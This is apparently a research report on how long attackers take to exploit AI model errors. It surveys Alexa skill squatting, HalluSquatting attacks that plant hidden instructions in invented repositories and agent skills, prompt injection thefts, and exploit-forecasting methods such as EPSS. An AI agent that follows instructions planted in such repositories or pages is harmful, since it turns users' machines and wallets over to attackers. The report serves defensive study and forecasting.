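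But defenders did make the models harder to reach. Facebook's spam filter, one of the case studies by Apruzzese's team, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block mass attacks, including repeated queries, so few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The filter also doesn't give its verdict immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell what worked. Such a filter would protect the models even if nobody had designed it with adversarial examples in mind.

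Low profit explains why attackers have made little or no use of altered stop signs better than it explains why spammers and malware authors have kept to simple tricks. Most criminals would earn nothing by making a stranger's car crash, but spammers make money by getting past filters. Malware authors also had strong reasons to fool classifiers, so lack of money can't be the general reason attackers have neglected these weaknesses.

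Unseen abuse is harder to rule out. An altered file that fools a malware detector doesn't trigger an alert, and an investigator who later finds the file may not check how it got through. A few sophisticated attackers could have used gradient-based attacks for years without anyone noticing. Widespread unnoticed use is less likely, because some attempts would have failed and left traces.

### Voice assistants that mishear names

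Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, runs other companies' apps, called skills. A user starts a skill by saying its name, and if Alexa misrecognizes the name, it may start another developer's skill. Since April 2017, users have been able to talk to a skill without first enabling it on their account, which removed a step at which they might have noticed the mistake.

In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) measured how consistently Alexa misheard words. They took recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times, which gave them 572,319 transcriptions. Alexa got 68.9% of them right. It did worst on short words, and it got some wrong every time.

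An attacker needs errors that are both frequent and predictable. For most words, Alexa either made few mistakes or made many different ones. But it got 24 of the 188 words (12.8%) wrong more than half the time, and for each of these, more than half of the errors were the same wrong word. In eight of the 24, Alexa confused homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". In another ten, it seems to have confused two similar sounds.

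The researchers then tested whether a skill with the wrong name could intercept requests for the right one. It did so at least once for 22 of the 24 words with predictable errors (91.7%). Because one interception was enough to count, this figure doesn't measure what share of users would end up in the wrong skill. In a variant, the researchers exploited errors specific to speakers from one region (successful in 72.7% of cases) or of one gender (83.3%). They ran everything in a developer environment, told Amazon, and never tried to publish a malicious skill.

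This is nearly the same idea as slopsquatting, and it came almost five years before Lanyado's warning. In both, a stranger claims a name that a machine regularly produces by mistake. The difference is that Alexa mishears a name the user said, while a language model makes one up.

There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal exploiting misheard skill names. Researchers have found skills with easily confused names in both Amazon's and Google's stores, but developers can choose similar names by coincidence.

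The most plausible reason attackers have made little or no use of malicious Alexa skills is that the payoff was small. An Alexa skill receives the user's request on its developer's server and sends back a reply. A malicious software package can steal passwords as soon as a programmer installs it, but a malicious skill would usually have to persuade the user to say something valuable aloud. Some skills did handle banking, and tens of millions of Americans owned a smart speaker, so the payoff wasn't zero. This explanation is an inference from how skills work, since nobody seems to have asked criminals or measured what such an attack would earn.

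The error may also have occurred less reliably in homes than in the study, which used clear recordings of single words. But the most predictable errors recurred across many speakers, so they weren't just artifacts of the study.

It is unclear whether defenders closed the gap. Alexa's accuracy has probably changed a lot since January 2018, but only a repeat of the measurement would show whether the 24 predictable errors have disappeared. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence with data from 116 users. It secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83%. At that error rate, the research prototype would reduce the risk without ending it, and it would protect ordinary users only if somebody adopted it.

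Abuse could also have gone unnoticed. Kumar's team collected the names of 25,150 Alexa skills in December 2017, and only 23,368 were distinct, so a skill with a familiar name would hardly have stood out. A user who reached the wrong skill might have blamed a speech recognition error and tried again.

### Invented repositories and agent skills

Programmers often ask a coding assistant to download a project by its short name. On GitHub, the address also includes the account that owns the project, so the assistant has to find the owner or guess. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) showed that assistants often guess wrong, and that an attacker could exploit this to feed them hidden instructions. The paper calls the attack HalluSquatting.

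The paper's abstract reports invented names in up to 85% of repository requests and up to 100% of requests for skills, which are add-ons for AI agents made of instructions and sometimes code. The detailed repository results go higher. When the researchers asked six models directly for ten popular projects created in 2025, 92.4% of the answers gave the wrong address, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. This is probably because the older projects were in the models' training data. Retraining would therefore fix the error for today's new projects, but not for projects created afterwards.

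A wrong address isn't always useful to an attacker, because many of the wrong answers named an account that somebody already owned and others contained only a placeholder. About 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects gave an address that an outsider could have claimed. That rate is still high compared with the rate for package names. The commercial models in Churilov's study invented at most 5% of those. Perhaps the rate is higher for addresses because a programmer who gives only a project's name leaves the model to fill in the rest.

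In tests of one coding assistant with three models, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the assistant searched the web first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of cases. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user worded the request, so two programmers using the same assistant could face very different risks.

The rates for skills are harder to generalize. With one model, 127 of 140 requests (90.7%) led to a name that nobody had registered, but the requests covered only 14 skills, which the researchers had chosen because their names looked easy to get wrong. The figure shows that some skills have dangerous names, but it doesn't measure how often requests for ordinary skills would lead to unregistered names.

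In full tests of the attack, Spira and colleagues succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts against coding assistants, with 20 attempts per test, and in 40% to 100% of attempts against personal assistants, with ten per test. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, so these results show that the attack works but give only a rough estimate of how often.

The researchers put only harmless copies of the real projects and skills online and added the malicious parts on their own machines. This protected other users, but it meant the study did not test whether the platforms' malware checks would have stopped the attack. The researchers say other studies have found such checks easy to evade.

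The researchers reported the problem to most of the affected companies before publication, and ten replied between February and May 2026. Seven treated it as outside the scope of their security programmes. The researchers then wrote to the safety team at one of the seven, and the team replied that it was processing such reports for evaluation. The other three companies said they would evaluate the problem or consider changes. Many of the refusals are defensible individually, since a platform can reasonably say that a wrong guess is the model's error, and a model's developer can say that another company's product acted on it. Together, though, they leave a known weakness that no company is clearly responsible for fixing. Churilov found a similar gap at npm, where there was nowhere to send a list of invented names.

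No malicious use of HalluSquatting has come to light, but it was published only five months ago, so the case is unresolved. Invented names had already reached agents through copied instruction files, as with react-codeshift. If invented packages, repositories and skills count as one failure mode, the wait for malicious use is already 42 months, counted from Lanyado's warning.

The explanations that fit Alexa fit agents less well. Attackers could gain a lot, because many of these assistants can run commands on the user's computer. The error is also easy to repeat, at least for recent projects and assistants that don't search. Defenders know that a search would prevent most of the mistakes, but the replies don't show that they require one.

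Attackers have other methods that work. Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills on the marketplace they tested, and don't suggest that any relied on a name invented by a model. Criminals have therefore already found this marketplace worth attacking, which makes future use of invented names more likely, but they can also reach victims without studying models' mistakes. An attack using an invented name could also have gone unnoticed, because a fake project with a plausible address looks like ordinary impersonation.

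### How much a long silence tells a forecaster

Five months without an attack should change a forecast much less than ten years without one. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between two possibilities. Either attackers will never use a weakness, or they will use it eventually, with a constant monthly risk and a 50% chance of an attack within 36 months. That is about how long it took from the prediction of indirect prompt injection to the unauthorized release of Cline. After t months without an attack, the probability that attackers will eventually use the weakness is

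P = 0.5^(t/36) / (1 + 0.5^(t/36))

This formula assumes that any attack would become known. The last column below instead assumes that half of these weaknesses would be exploited without anyone noticing, so it includes the chance that an attack has already happened. All waits run to December 2026.

| Weakness | Published as a risk | Months without a confirmed attack | Probability of use if every attack comes to light | Probability of use if half never do |
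| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples, narrow sense | August 2016 at the latest | 124 | 8% | 35% |
| Misheard Alexa skill names | August 2018 | 100 | 13% | 36% |
| Invented repositories and agent skills | July 2026 | 5 | 48% | 49% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the starting odds and the 36 months are assumptions. But they show that the odds depend heavily on whether anyone would notice an attack. With perfect reporting, ten years without a reported attack would nearly settle the question for adversarial examples. If half of the attacks stay hidden, a forecaster should still give adversarial examples about one chance in three. A better search for past attacks could therefore improve the forecast more than waiting several more years.

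The monthly risk is also probably not constant. Hidden instructions in web pages were of limited use to thieves until agents had passwords and wallets, and then the losses came within months of each other. The record on adversarial examples comes mostly from spam filters, phishing detectors and image classifiers, so it would be weaker evidence about a new system where fooling a classifier earned more money or simple tricks no longer worked.

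## How well earlier forecasts of exploitation did

The starting odds in that calculation were assumptions, because there have been too few attacks on AI models to estimate them from. Attackers have exploited thousands of ordinary software flaws, so people who forecast those exploits can check their probabilities against what happened.

The CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, had more than 318,000 entries by mid-2026. Companies can't fix every flaw that affects them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws each month. Many companies start with the flaws that score highest on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity up to 10. But attackers may not be interested in a severe flaw, and the commonly used CVSS score doesn't change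 when somebody publishes code to exploit the flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use each flaw. Its first version needed only 16 facts about a flaw and forecast exploitation over the next year. Users found a year too long for planning repairs, so later versions give the probability that somebody will record exploitation within the next 30 days.

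The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477 inputs. Many stay the same, such as the software's maker and the type of weakness, but others change, including the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter, published attack code, and whether hacking tools support the attack. The model is a long series of decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. It learns which combinations of inputs preceded exploitation and updates its scores daily.

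The records of exploitation come from network sensors and decoy machines run by four organizations. They include failed attempts and attempts on machines that didn't have the flaw. A score of 0.2 therefore means a 20% chance that the sensors and decoys will detect an attempt, not a 20% chance that a particular company will suffer a break-in.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts the 30-day score into a yearly one:

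P₃₆₅ = 1 − (1 − P₃₀)^(365/30)

The formula converts a 30-day score of 5% into 46% over a year. It assumes that the risk is the same every month and that a month without attacks doesn't change the risk for the next. But attackers keep returning to the same flaws. In December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts on about 4% of all published flaws. The formula would turn that into about 40% a year for the average flaw, but exploitation has ever been observed for only about 6% of published flaws.

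### Coverage and efficiency

Suppose there are 1,000 published flaws and attackers will exploit 40 of them in the next 30 days. One company fixes the 500 most severe flaws, including 30 of the 40. Its *coverage*, the share of exploited flaws that it fixed, is 30/40, or 75%. Its *efficiency*, the share of its fixes that dealt with an exploited flaw, is 30/500, or 6%. A second company fixes the 64 flaws with the highest EPSS scores, also including 30 of the 40. It has the same coverage with about an eighth as many fixes, so its efficiency is 30/64, or 47%.

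These numbers are close to the real ones in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which compares EPSS v4 with a policy of fixing every vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more.

A forecaster needs to report both measures because either is easy to maximize alone. Fixing all 1,000 flaws would give a company perfect coverage but 4% efficiency, while fixing only one flaw already under attack would give it perfect efficiency but 2.5% coverage.

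Jacobs and colleagues tested the third version on events that were not in its training data. They trained it on data up to 31 October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and counted the exploitation recorded over the next 30 days. They also tested some simple rules on the same flaws.

| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Efficiency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those an attacker can use without an account | 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
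| Those that let an attacker run code | 17% | 11.4% | 48% |
| Those on the US government's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Those with an attack in Metasploit, a popular hacking toolkit | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| Those with an EPSS score of at least 0.36 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The Metasploit rule is a good warning sign in the sense that it is more common before exploitation, since 60.5% is about 15 times the base rate for that month. But it would have missed 85% of the exploited flaws. EPSS did much better by combining many signs, none of which was enough alone.

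A forecaster's probabilities should also be *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues plotted predicted against observed rates and found a close match. They also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if exploitation occurred and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

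EPSS scored 0.0162, where zero is perfect. Exploitation is so rare that even a forecaster who gave every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower than that, which is a large improvement.

The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May, against 0.514 for the fourth version, on a scale where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model would get 1. The company builds EPSS and sells services based on it, but the forecasts are public, so outsiders can test them. The third version scored 0.779 in 2022 on what appears to be a similar scale, but the versions were tested on different months, and the developers have since added malware and attacks on individual computers to what counts as exploitation, so the lower scores don't show that the newer versions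 are worse.

Forecasts also go out of date. According to Empirical Security, the third version became slightly less accurate over the two years after its release. Attackers change their habits, so a model trained on old attacks has to be retrained to stay accurate.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Jacobs and colleagues found records of exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022 for 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* later found that about 6% of 237,687 flaws had been exploited. Empirical Security's *Performance* (2026) counted more than 19,000 exploited flaws, about 6% of the 318,000 then published. The percentage barely changed, but all three counts come from overlapping groups of people and probably use much of the same data.

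The security company VulnCheck reports a much lower rate. In *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, Condon (2026) says that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws published that year. CyberScoop gives the count as 422 of more than 40,000.

Part of the difference is due to time, since a flaw published in December 2025 had only a few weeks to be exploited before the count ended. Cyentia found that half of exploited flaws are first attacked within about 139 days of publication. If attacks arrive at a steady rate consistent with that median, a year-end count would include a little over half of the exploited flaws. That would reduce 6% to about 3%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from what each organization accepts as evidence. EPSS counts a failed attempt on the wrong machine, but VulnCheck may not.

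Most flaws that attackers exploit affect few organizations. Half of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's data never appeared at more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% of them appeared at more than 10%. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a flaw will be exploited may still be wrong about whether exploitation will become widespread.

Published attack code predicts exploitation less well than inclusion in a maintained toolkit does. VulnCheck tracked attack code for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. Even if all 422 exploited flaws were among them, that would be only about 4% of the flaws with published code. Condon attributes part of the year's rise in such code to AI-written examples, many of which don't work or are fake.

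An earlier study by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found a stronger link between public exploit code and exploitation. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 28% of the flaws from 2023 with public exploit code were known to have been exploited. That is well above the rate for all flaws, but some of the code may have appeared after the attacks. Mandiant found no consistent relationship between when code was released and when flaws were exploited, and thought that the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target mattered more.

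### An average below zero

Mandiant also publishes a widely quoted measure of attackers' speed called *time to exploit*, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

The average number of days from patch to exploitation can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines these flaws as *zero-days*. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 5 days before, and a third 24 days after, the average is (−40 − 5 + 24)/3, or −7 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the actual average as a sign that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is released.

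The average can also fall without attackers working faster, if investigators get better at finding zero-days or software makers take longer to patch them. In 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's study (70%) were zero-days, up from 61% or 62% in earlier years. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* says that better detection may explain some of the increase, and that many dates of first exploitation are estimates because companies often disclose only the month or quarter.

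Attackers seem to have sped up somewhat. Of the 41 flaws from 2023 that they first exploited after a patch, they exploited 56% within a month of the patch and only two after more than six months. In earlier years, at least a quarter took more than six months. But these figures have the same bias towards fast cases as other studies of recently exploited flaws.

The average time to exploitation doesn't measure how many flaws attackers exploit. It would be the same whether Mandiant's 138 flaws came from 1,000 published flaws or from 100,000. In 2025, exploitation began an estimated week before the patch on average, but attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's new flaws by the end of December. Readers need both figures, because the first alone might suggest that patching is pointless and the second alone that it can wait.

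The average also hides the cases where defenders had time to act. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day they were published in the CVE list, up from 23.6% a year earlier. Exploitation of the other 71% came later, and more than half of the 884 had CVE identifiers from before 2025. These results don't contradict Mandiant's, because Garrity counts from publication instead of from the patch and uses a different sample.

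Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. This figure covers only exploited flaws, and it partly measures how quickly officials update the list. Rapid7 also confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Working out whether the risk per flaw also doubled would require the total number of severe flaws in both years.

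### Broad forecasts of AI misuse

Forecasts about AI have mostly been much less specific. The best known is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It predicted that progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make attacks more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. It also predicted that attackers would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often as those systems spread.

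The paper considers technologies that existed in 2018 or were plausible within five years, but it sets no date by which crimes should happen. It says its scenarios are "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and that some may never occur even if they become possible. Its general predictions apply only if adequate defences don't develop. Readers therefore shouldn't count an attack that never came as an error, or give the paper full credit for every attack that did.

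Some of its expectations are specific enough to compare with later events.

| What Brundage and colleagues expected | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| AI lets attackers personalize phishing on a large scale | Mandiant saw criminals and state groups use AI this way in 2025, but email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions |
| Attackers use altered images to fool AI systems, for example to crash self-driving cars | There appears to be no confirmed criminal case |
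| Attackers poison the data that models learn from | Propagandists have probably tried, with uncertain effects |
| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | By 2026, Anthropic was recommending EPSS to help security teams cope with a surge in flaws |

The paper's forecast was mostly right about the direction, including that unsolved weaknesses become more attractive to attackers as more people depend on the systems that have them. It was less successful at naming the weaknesses. Its examples were poisoned training data, altered inputs and badly designed goals for autonomous systems, which were prominent research topics at the time. They didn't include models inventing package names or obeying text on web pages. The language models of 2018 could do little useful programming or browsing, so few people had reason to think about either error.

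The phishing result also shows how a correct prediction about technology can mislead about crime. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease the trade-off between the number of attacks and the care taken over each. Mandiant found attackers using language models to write personal, rapport-building messages. But voice phishing was the method that grew most visibly in its 2025 investigations, reaching 11% of intrusions, and Help Net Security describes it as requiring live human engagement. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

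For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues asked a workshop of academics, police, officials and people from industry to rank possible crimes by harm, criminal profit, feasibility and how hard they would be to stop. Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked highest, while AI-written fake reviews were among the crimes of least concern. Fake reviews have since become part of the trade in manipulated chatbot answers. That doesn't prove the ranking wrong, because a common crime can do little harm, and a ranking that combines harm with feasibility isn't a prediction of which crimes will happen most often or soonest.

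OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, came closer to the errors that people have exploited. In August 2023 it published its first list for applications built on language models, which ranked prompt injection first and overreliance on models ninth. As an example of overreliance, it described a programmer who trusts a model's suggestion of a nonexistent package and ends up installing malware. The next edition, in November 2024, kept prompt injection first and described attackers looking for package names that coding assistants often invent.

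That order implied that prompt injection was the more urgent problem, and so far it has been. Attackers have used it to take money, while no attack using invented package names has been confirmed. But getting one pair in the right order could easily be luck, and the lists give no probabilities or dates. They were also written after the first public warnings about both problems, so they mainly show that security specialists took those warnings seriously. Greshake and colleagues had already named the main harms of indirect prompt injection in February 2023, but they also did not say when to expect them.

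The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did give both a probability and a deadline. In January 2024, it said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence assessments use "almost certain" for a probability of at least 95%. But the NCSC didn't say how to separate the effect of AI from other causes of a change in attacks. Kutscher's view that AI didn't directly cause the breaches of 2025 is compatible with the forecast, since AI can help an attacker write messages or code without directly causing a breach.

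In a second assessment, published in May 2025 and looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. Mandiant's average has fallen, but it had already been falling since 2018, before attackers had useful language models. A fair test would compare the recent fall with the fall that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

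### Questions that can be settled

Forecasting markets and expert panels try to avoid these arguments by fixing a question's wording, deadline and evidence in advance. Even that is difficult for attacks on model errors. Suppose a market had asked in June 2023 whether attackers would exploit package names invented by models before December 2026. The answer would depend on the rules for settling the question:

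| What counts as yes | Answer by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody publishes malware under a name that a model is known to have invented earlier | Yes |
| There is also evidence that the attacker got the name from a model | No |
| There is also a victim who installed the package on a model's advice | No |

The second and third rules describe the attack people worry about, but they require evidence that registries don't collect. A market using either rule could settle on "no" even if such attacks were happening regularly. The first rule is easy to apply, but a coincidence would satisfy it. Forecasters might therefore give the same probability despite disagreeing sharply about the danger, or agree about the danger but give different probabilities because they read the rules differently.

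Forecasts about prompt injection would be easier to resolve if they were about stolen money. A question about the first documented theft by prompt injection outside a game would have had a clear answer in May 2026, when an attacker emptied Grok's wallet, because the transfers were public and the owner noticed. Most of the money was later returned, so the question's writer would still have needed to specify whether that affected the answer.

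### What carries over to model errors

The basic method of EPSS can be applied to more than software flaws. A forecaster can define an event and a time window, give each case a probability, and report coverage, efficiency and calibration when the window closes. The forecaster can also compare the results with those of a simple rule, as Jacobs and colleagues did, to see whether a more complicated method is worth using. A security company could publish such figures for its predictions about AI.

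Most of the data behind EPSS has no equivalent for AI model errors, starting with a full catalogue. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counted 330 AI-related entries in the CVE list for 2025, up from 168 in 2024, but these are disclosed flaws in AI tools and the software around them. Cisco Talos warns that the data leaves out risks such as *jailbreaking* (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and misinformation from hallucination. Nobody assigns an identifying number to a model error when users first notice it, so errors that attackers later exploit are much more likely to be recorded than those they ignore.

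EPSS also relies on agreed ways to detect exploitation. Its sensors recognize attacks by their *signatures*, patterns that somebody has described in advance. They miss attacks without a signature, work best on machines exposed to the internet, and can't distinguish criminals from researchers. Jacobs and colleagues think researchers account for little of the activity. Researchers and defenders made most of the known deliberate registrations of invented package names, so the same assumption would badly distort the results there. To detect text that steers a chatbot's answer, a sensor would have to recognize content such as a false product review, which has no fixed pattern.

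A patch for ordinary software usually comes out on a known date and removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Mandiant's measure counts from that date, but model errors rarely have one. A developer may reduce an error in one model while other companies' models keep making it, and the same model may make or avoid it depending on the user's wording and whether the model searches the web first. An error may also become half as common without disappearing, so a forecaster would have to choose how rare it must be to count as fixed.

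The shortage of past attacks may be the hardest problem to fix. Empirical Security trains its models on more than 19,000 exploited flaws, whereas attackers are documented to have exploited about ten kinds of model error at most. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten errors a 20% chance of exploitation. If those estimates are right and the cases are independent, two errors would be exploited on average, but there is an 11% chance that none would be and a 12% chance that four or more would be. A well-calibrated forecaster could get either result, so ten cases can expose only very bad forecasts.

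Individual instances are more numerous, and invented package names come closest to meeting the requirements of EPSS, because Churilov's list works as a catalogue and registries record when somebody takes a name. The obvious forecast is that the names most at risk are the 104 that all five models invented, which make up 4.6% of the list. Only one of them was among the 25 that somebody registered, so the forecast had 4% coverage and about 1% efficiency. Choosing 104 names from the list at random would have done about as well on average. With only 25 registrations, though, a moderately useful predictor could look useless by chance.

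## Lead times and warning signs across the cases

The table below compares eight kinds of weakness, far fewer than the number of invented names. Five of the eight have no confirmed attack. Lead time is the number of months from a weakness's publication as a risk to its first documented malicious or manipulative use. Where no use is confirmed, it is counted to December 2026 instead.

| Weakness | Noticed | Published as a risk | Demonstrated | First documented use | In wide use | Lead time | First users | Evidence of conversion |
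| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | Sept 2022 | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | July 2025 | Not for theft | 29 (39 to the first theft of money) | Pranksters and site owners, then academic authors | Strong |
| Marketing in chatbot answers | Undated | Feb 2023 | Nov 2023 | Oct 2025 or Feb 2026 | Feb–March 2026 | 32–36, probably too long | Businesses and search marketers | Strong |
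| State propaganda in chatbot answers | June 2024 at the latest | Feb 2023 | Nov 2023, with marketing text | Jan 2025 or June 2026 | Unclear | 23–40 | Propagandists | Probable |
| Invented package names | By June 2023 | June 2023 | June 2023 | None confirmed | No | Over 42 (32–41 if a suspected case was deliberate) | Researchers and defenders | Weak, unresolved |
| Invented web addresses | By June 2023 | July 2025 | Measured only | None confirmed | No | Over 17 (9 if a suspected case was deliberate) | Perhaps phishers | Weak, unresolved |
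| Invented repositories and agent skills | By July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | None | No | Over 5 | Researchers | None, unresolved |
| Adversarial examples calculated from gradients | Dec 2013 | Aug 2016 at the latest | Dec 2013, on research models | None confirmed | No | Over 124 | Researchers | None |
| Misheard Alexa skill names | By Aug 2018 | Aug 2018 | Aug 2018 | None confirmed | No | Over 100 | Researchers | None |

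Marketing is the only case clearly in wide use for manipulation, since Germain, Microsoft and Chinese state television all reported it within about two months. Most hidden instructions come from site owners, and only a few thefts are known.

The stages don't always come in order. Greshake and colleagues predicted manipulated answers 16 months before NewsGuard reported that chatbots were repeating stories from Dougan's fake news sites.

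### Are attackers getting faster?

These cases can't show whether lead times are shortening. The lead times for all three weaknesses with a documented use start from the same paper, published in February 2023, so there is no earlier or later group to compare them with. The weaknesses published in 2025 and 2026 have gone 17 and 5 months without a documented use. The shortest estimated lead time is 23 months, so it is too early to tell from these newer weaknesses whether attackers have become faster, become slower or stayed the same.

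The two oldest weaknesses have gone unused for eight and ten years, probably because adversarial examples and misheard skill names were unattractive to attackers. They might have gone unused even if researchers had published them in 2023, so the long gaps may not mean that attackers became quicker in the 2020s.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps unfinished cases in the count, gives a rough picture. If Dougan's talk dates the propaganda case, the three uses came after 23, 29 and 32 months, and the share still unexploited after that is

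5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.50

Dating propaganda from June 2026 also gives a share of 0.50, but only after 40 months. If the npm package unused-imports was a deliberate attack on an invented name, the share falls to 0.33, so one doubtful case moves the estimate by 17 percentage points. The three uses also aren't independent, because they all became worthwhile as chatbots gained users and powers.

Attackers can move much faster against a new product, as they did at Cline, than against a new kind of weakness. A company that launches a similar agent today shouldn't expect years of warning.

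### Attacks have to pay on average

Most people are careless online and come to little harm. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords between accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. They explain the gap by treating an attack as a business. Someone who attacks many people at once can expect to earn

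U = (1 − P) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C

Here pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, P is the chance that a bank or another company stops the fraud anyway, and C is the cost of attacking everybody. The attack is worth doing only if U is above zero and no other attack pays better.

A bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password is fairly safe, because nobody can tell in advance which customers the attack will work on. Suppose that 1% of people use such a password, that software can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share the money.

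An attack can work exactly as researchers demonstrated and still lose money because too few people are vulnerable, they have too little to steal, or too many attackers are competing for them. Thieves may also have an easier option. Researchers found an elegant way to defeat the PIN check on European bank cards, but Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves could use American cards, which lacked that protection.

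*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes two ways attackers can make money from a large population. They can keep their costs from growing in proportion to the number of targets, or they can find the worthwhile targets efficiently. Both apply to model errors. A marketer's page can influence the answer for everyone who asks a chatbot the same question, at no extra cost per person. Cline's agent and Grok's wallet were publicly visible, so an attacker didn't have to try thousands of targets to find them.

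The theory also predicts that everybody can be careless and still be protected if they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then catches enough of them. Models' invented package names are only partly varied. For an average pair of Churilov's five models, about 22% of the names invented by either model were invented by both. The names that all five invented should have been the most attractive to attackers, but people didn't register them more often than the rest. Registry rules block some of these names, but the result still doesn't support the theory.

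Florêncio and Herley deliberately limit their model to attackers who want money from strangers. The model leaves out curiosity, revenge, fame and spying as motives, so it can't explain the pranksters of 2022 or the propagandists.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Even a profitable attack may have to wait if an older one still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the observation that writing a new exploit (the code that takes advantage of a flaw) is expensive, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. In their model, an attacker puts off the new exploit as long as

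C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) · (θ′ − θ)

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each computer, and N is the number of computers the attacker might target. The attacker can reach a share θ of them with the old exploits and θ′ with the new one added. λ is the rate at which owners fix their computers, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later.

Suppose there are a million computers, the new exploit would add 1% of them, λ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. The right side is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the attacker waits if the exploit costs more than the revenue from 2,000 computers. If the new exploit reaches only computers that the old one already reaches, the right side is zero and the attacker waits if the exploit costs anything.

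The researchers tested the model on pairs of attacks against the same type of machine, using records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers over up to three years. The later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the two attacks were about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers also rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer, where the second exploit was mostly a copy of the first and so took almost no work to write.

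The pace might also be slow because only a few people can write good exploits, or because attackers have trouble finding suppliers. The statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and the data are from 2013 or earlier. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialized groups that pursue a few valuable targets, so the model wouldn't cover a state agency preparing an attack on one company.

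Allodi's theory of work aversion predicts that criminals will exploit a model error early if they can reuse what they already have or reach new victims, and late if an old method reaches the same victims. The two theories lead to different predictions for invented package names. Registering a name is free, so by Florêncio and Herley's reasoning even a few installations might pay. But the victims are mostly programmers whom attackers can already reach with misspelled names, so Allodi's attacker has less reason to adopt the new method. The absence of a confirmed case in 42 months fits work aversion better, although there would also be no confirmed cases if attacks had gone unnoticed.

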